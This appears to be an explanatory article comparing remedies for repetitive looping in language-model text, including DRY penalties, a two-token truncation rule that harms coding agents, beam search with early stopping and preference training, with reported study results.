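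Roush and colleagues conclude that DRY replaced loops with text that was more varied but no better. The same models already wrote poorly at this length, and penalizing repeated phrases can't give a story a plot. Each score came from a modest number of stories and one automatic judge, so a small improvement might have gone unnoticed, though a large one probably would not have.

Much of the looping came from forcing the models to continue without stopping. In a separate test, Roush and colleagues let models stop and then prompted them to continue, up to the same total length. The loop rate with top-p sampling was 50% instead of 95%, and the score for the last passage was 4.2 instead of 2.5. The comparison is rough because the set of models differed slightly, but the improvement was much larger than any from DRY.

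Results for shorter text are similar. Weidmann and colleagues had three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters write up to 256 tokens in response to stories, conversations and other prompts. DRY cut the share of tokens that continued a repeated run of at least four tokens from 12.4% to 6.5%. A control that penalized random tokens equally often cut it only to 12.1%, so almost all of the reduction came from targeting repeated phrases. MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text, rose from 0.077 to 0.095 with DRY and fell to 0.068 with an n-gram ban. But the random control also raised it, to 0.085, which is a little under half of DRY's gain.

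#### Keeping a second option open

A remedy that removed most loops from fiction also damaged computer code. Roush and colleagues changed the truncation rule to always keep at least two candidate tokens, which prevents the sampler from getting locked into a loop. With top-nσ sampling at a temperature of 2, this cut the loop rate in the forced stories from 75% to 2% and left the quality score unchanged at about 3.3.

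They then used the same rule for agents that fix bugs in real software by typing commands. Without the second token, agents built on Qwen3.5 models resolved at least 45% of the issues in every test at temperatures of 1.5 and 2. With it, they resolved 42% at 1.5 and 22% at 2. Malformed commands per task rose from 0.04 to 1.4 at 1.5 and from 0.06 to 9.6 at 2. A story can continue in many ways after almost any word, but a command often has only one correct next symbol, and the rule gave the sampler a chance to choose a wrong one at every step.

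### Settings for deployed models

Developers running these models have to choose settings before they know what users will ask. Chen and Wang's default settings, taken from the developers of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, are a temperature of 0.6 and truncation, with no penalty on repetition. Ollama's default repetition penalty of 1.1 did little damage to JSON in Hollows's test, but the same value has a stronger effect on some models than on others, so one result does not show that it is safe elsewhere.

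*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) compares remedies for three kinds of repetition found in a production system. A presence penalty worked for only one of them. Beam search with early stopping brought all three close to zero, but considerable repetition remained without early stopping. In Welleck and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, beam search produced more repetition than greedy decoding. Early stopping likely explains the difference. A looping text doesn't end, so a search that stops as soon as it has enough finished texts will return one that escaped the loop. Beam search takes more computation per answer, however, because it extends several partial texts at once.

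The other remedy that worked for all three was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Here the pairs taught the model to avoid repetitive answers. Because this changes the model itself, the decoder doesn't have to block any tokens. But poorly chosen pairs could still teach a model to avoid repetition that users want.

Weidmann and colleagues consider DRY safe to leave on by default in general-purpose chat. Chen and Wang's results suggest it isn't for smaller models, at least when users ask for mathematics, data files or exact copies. Chen and Wang recommend DRY-C for long lists, where DRY's penalty pushes the model towards new items, and the count term alone for reasoning and copying. The count term alone is more selective, but on four of their five models it produced 4.2 to 6.5 points fewer of the requested list items than DRY.
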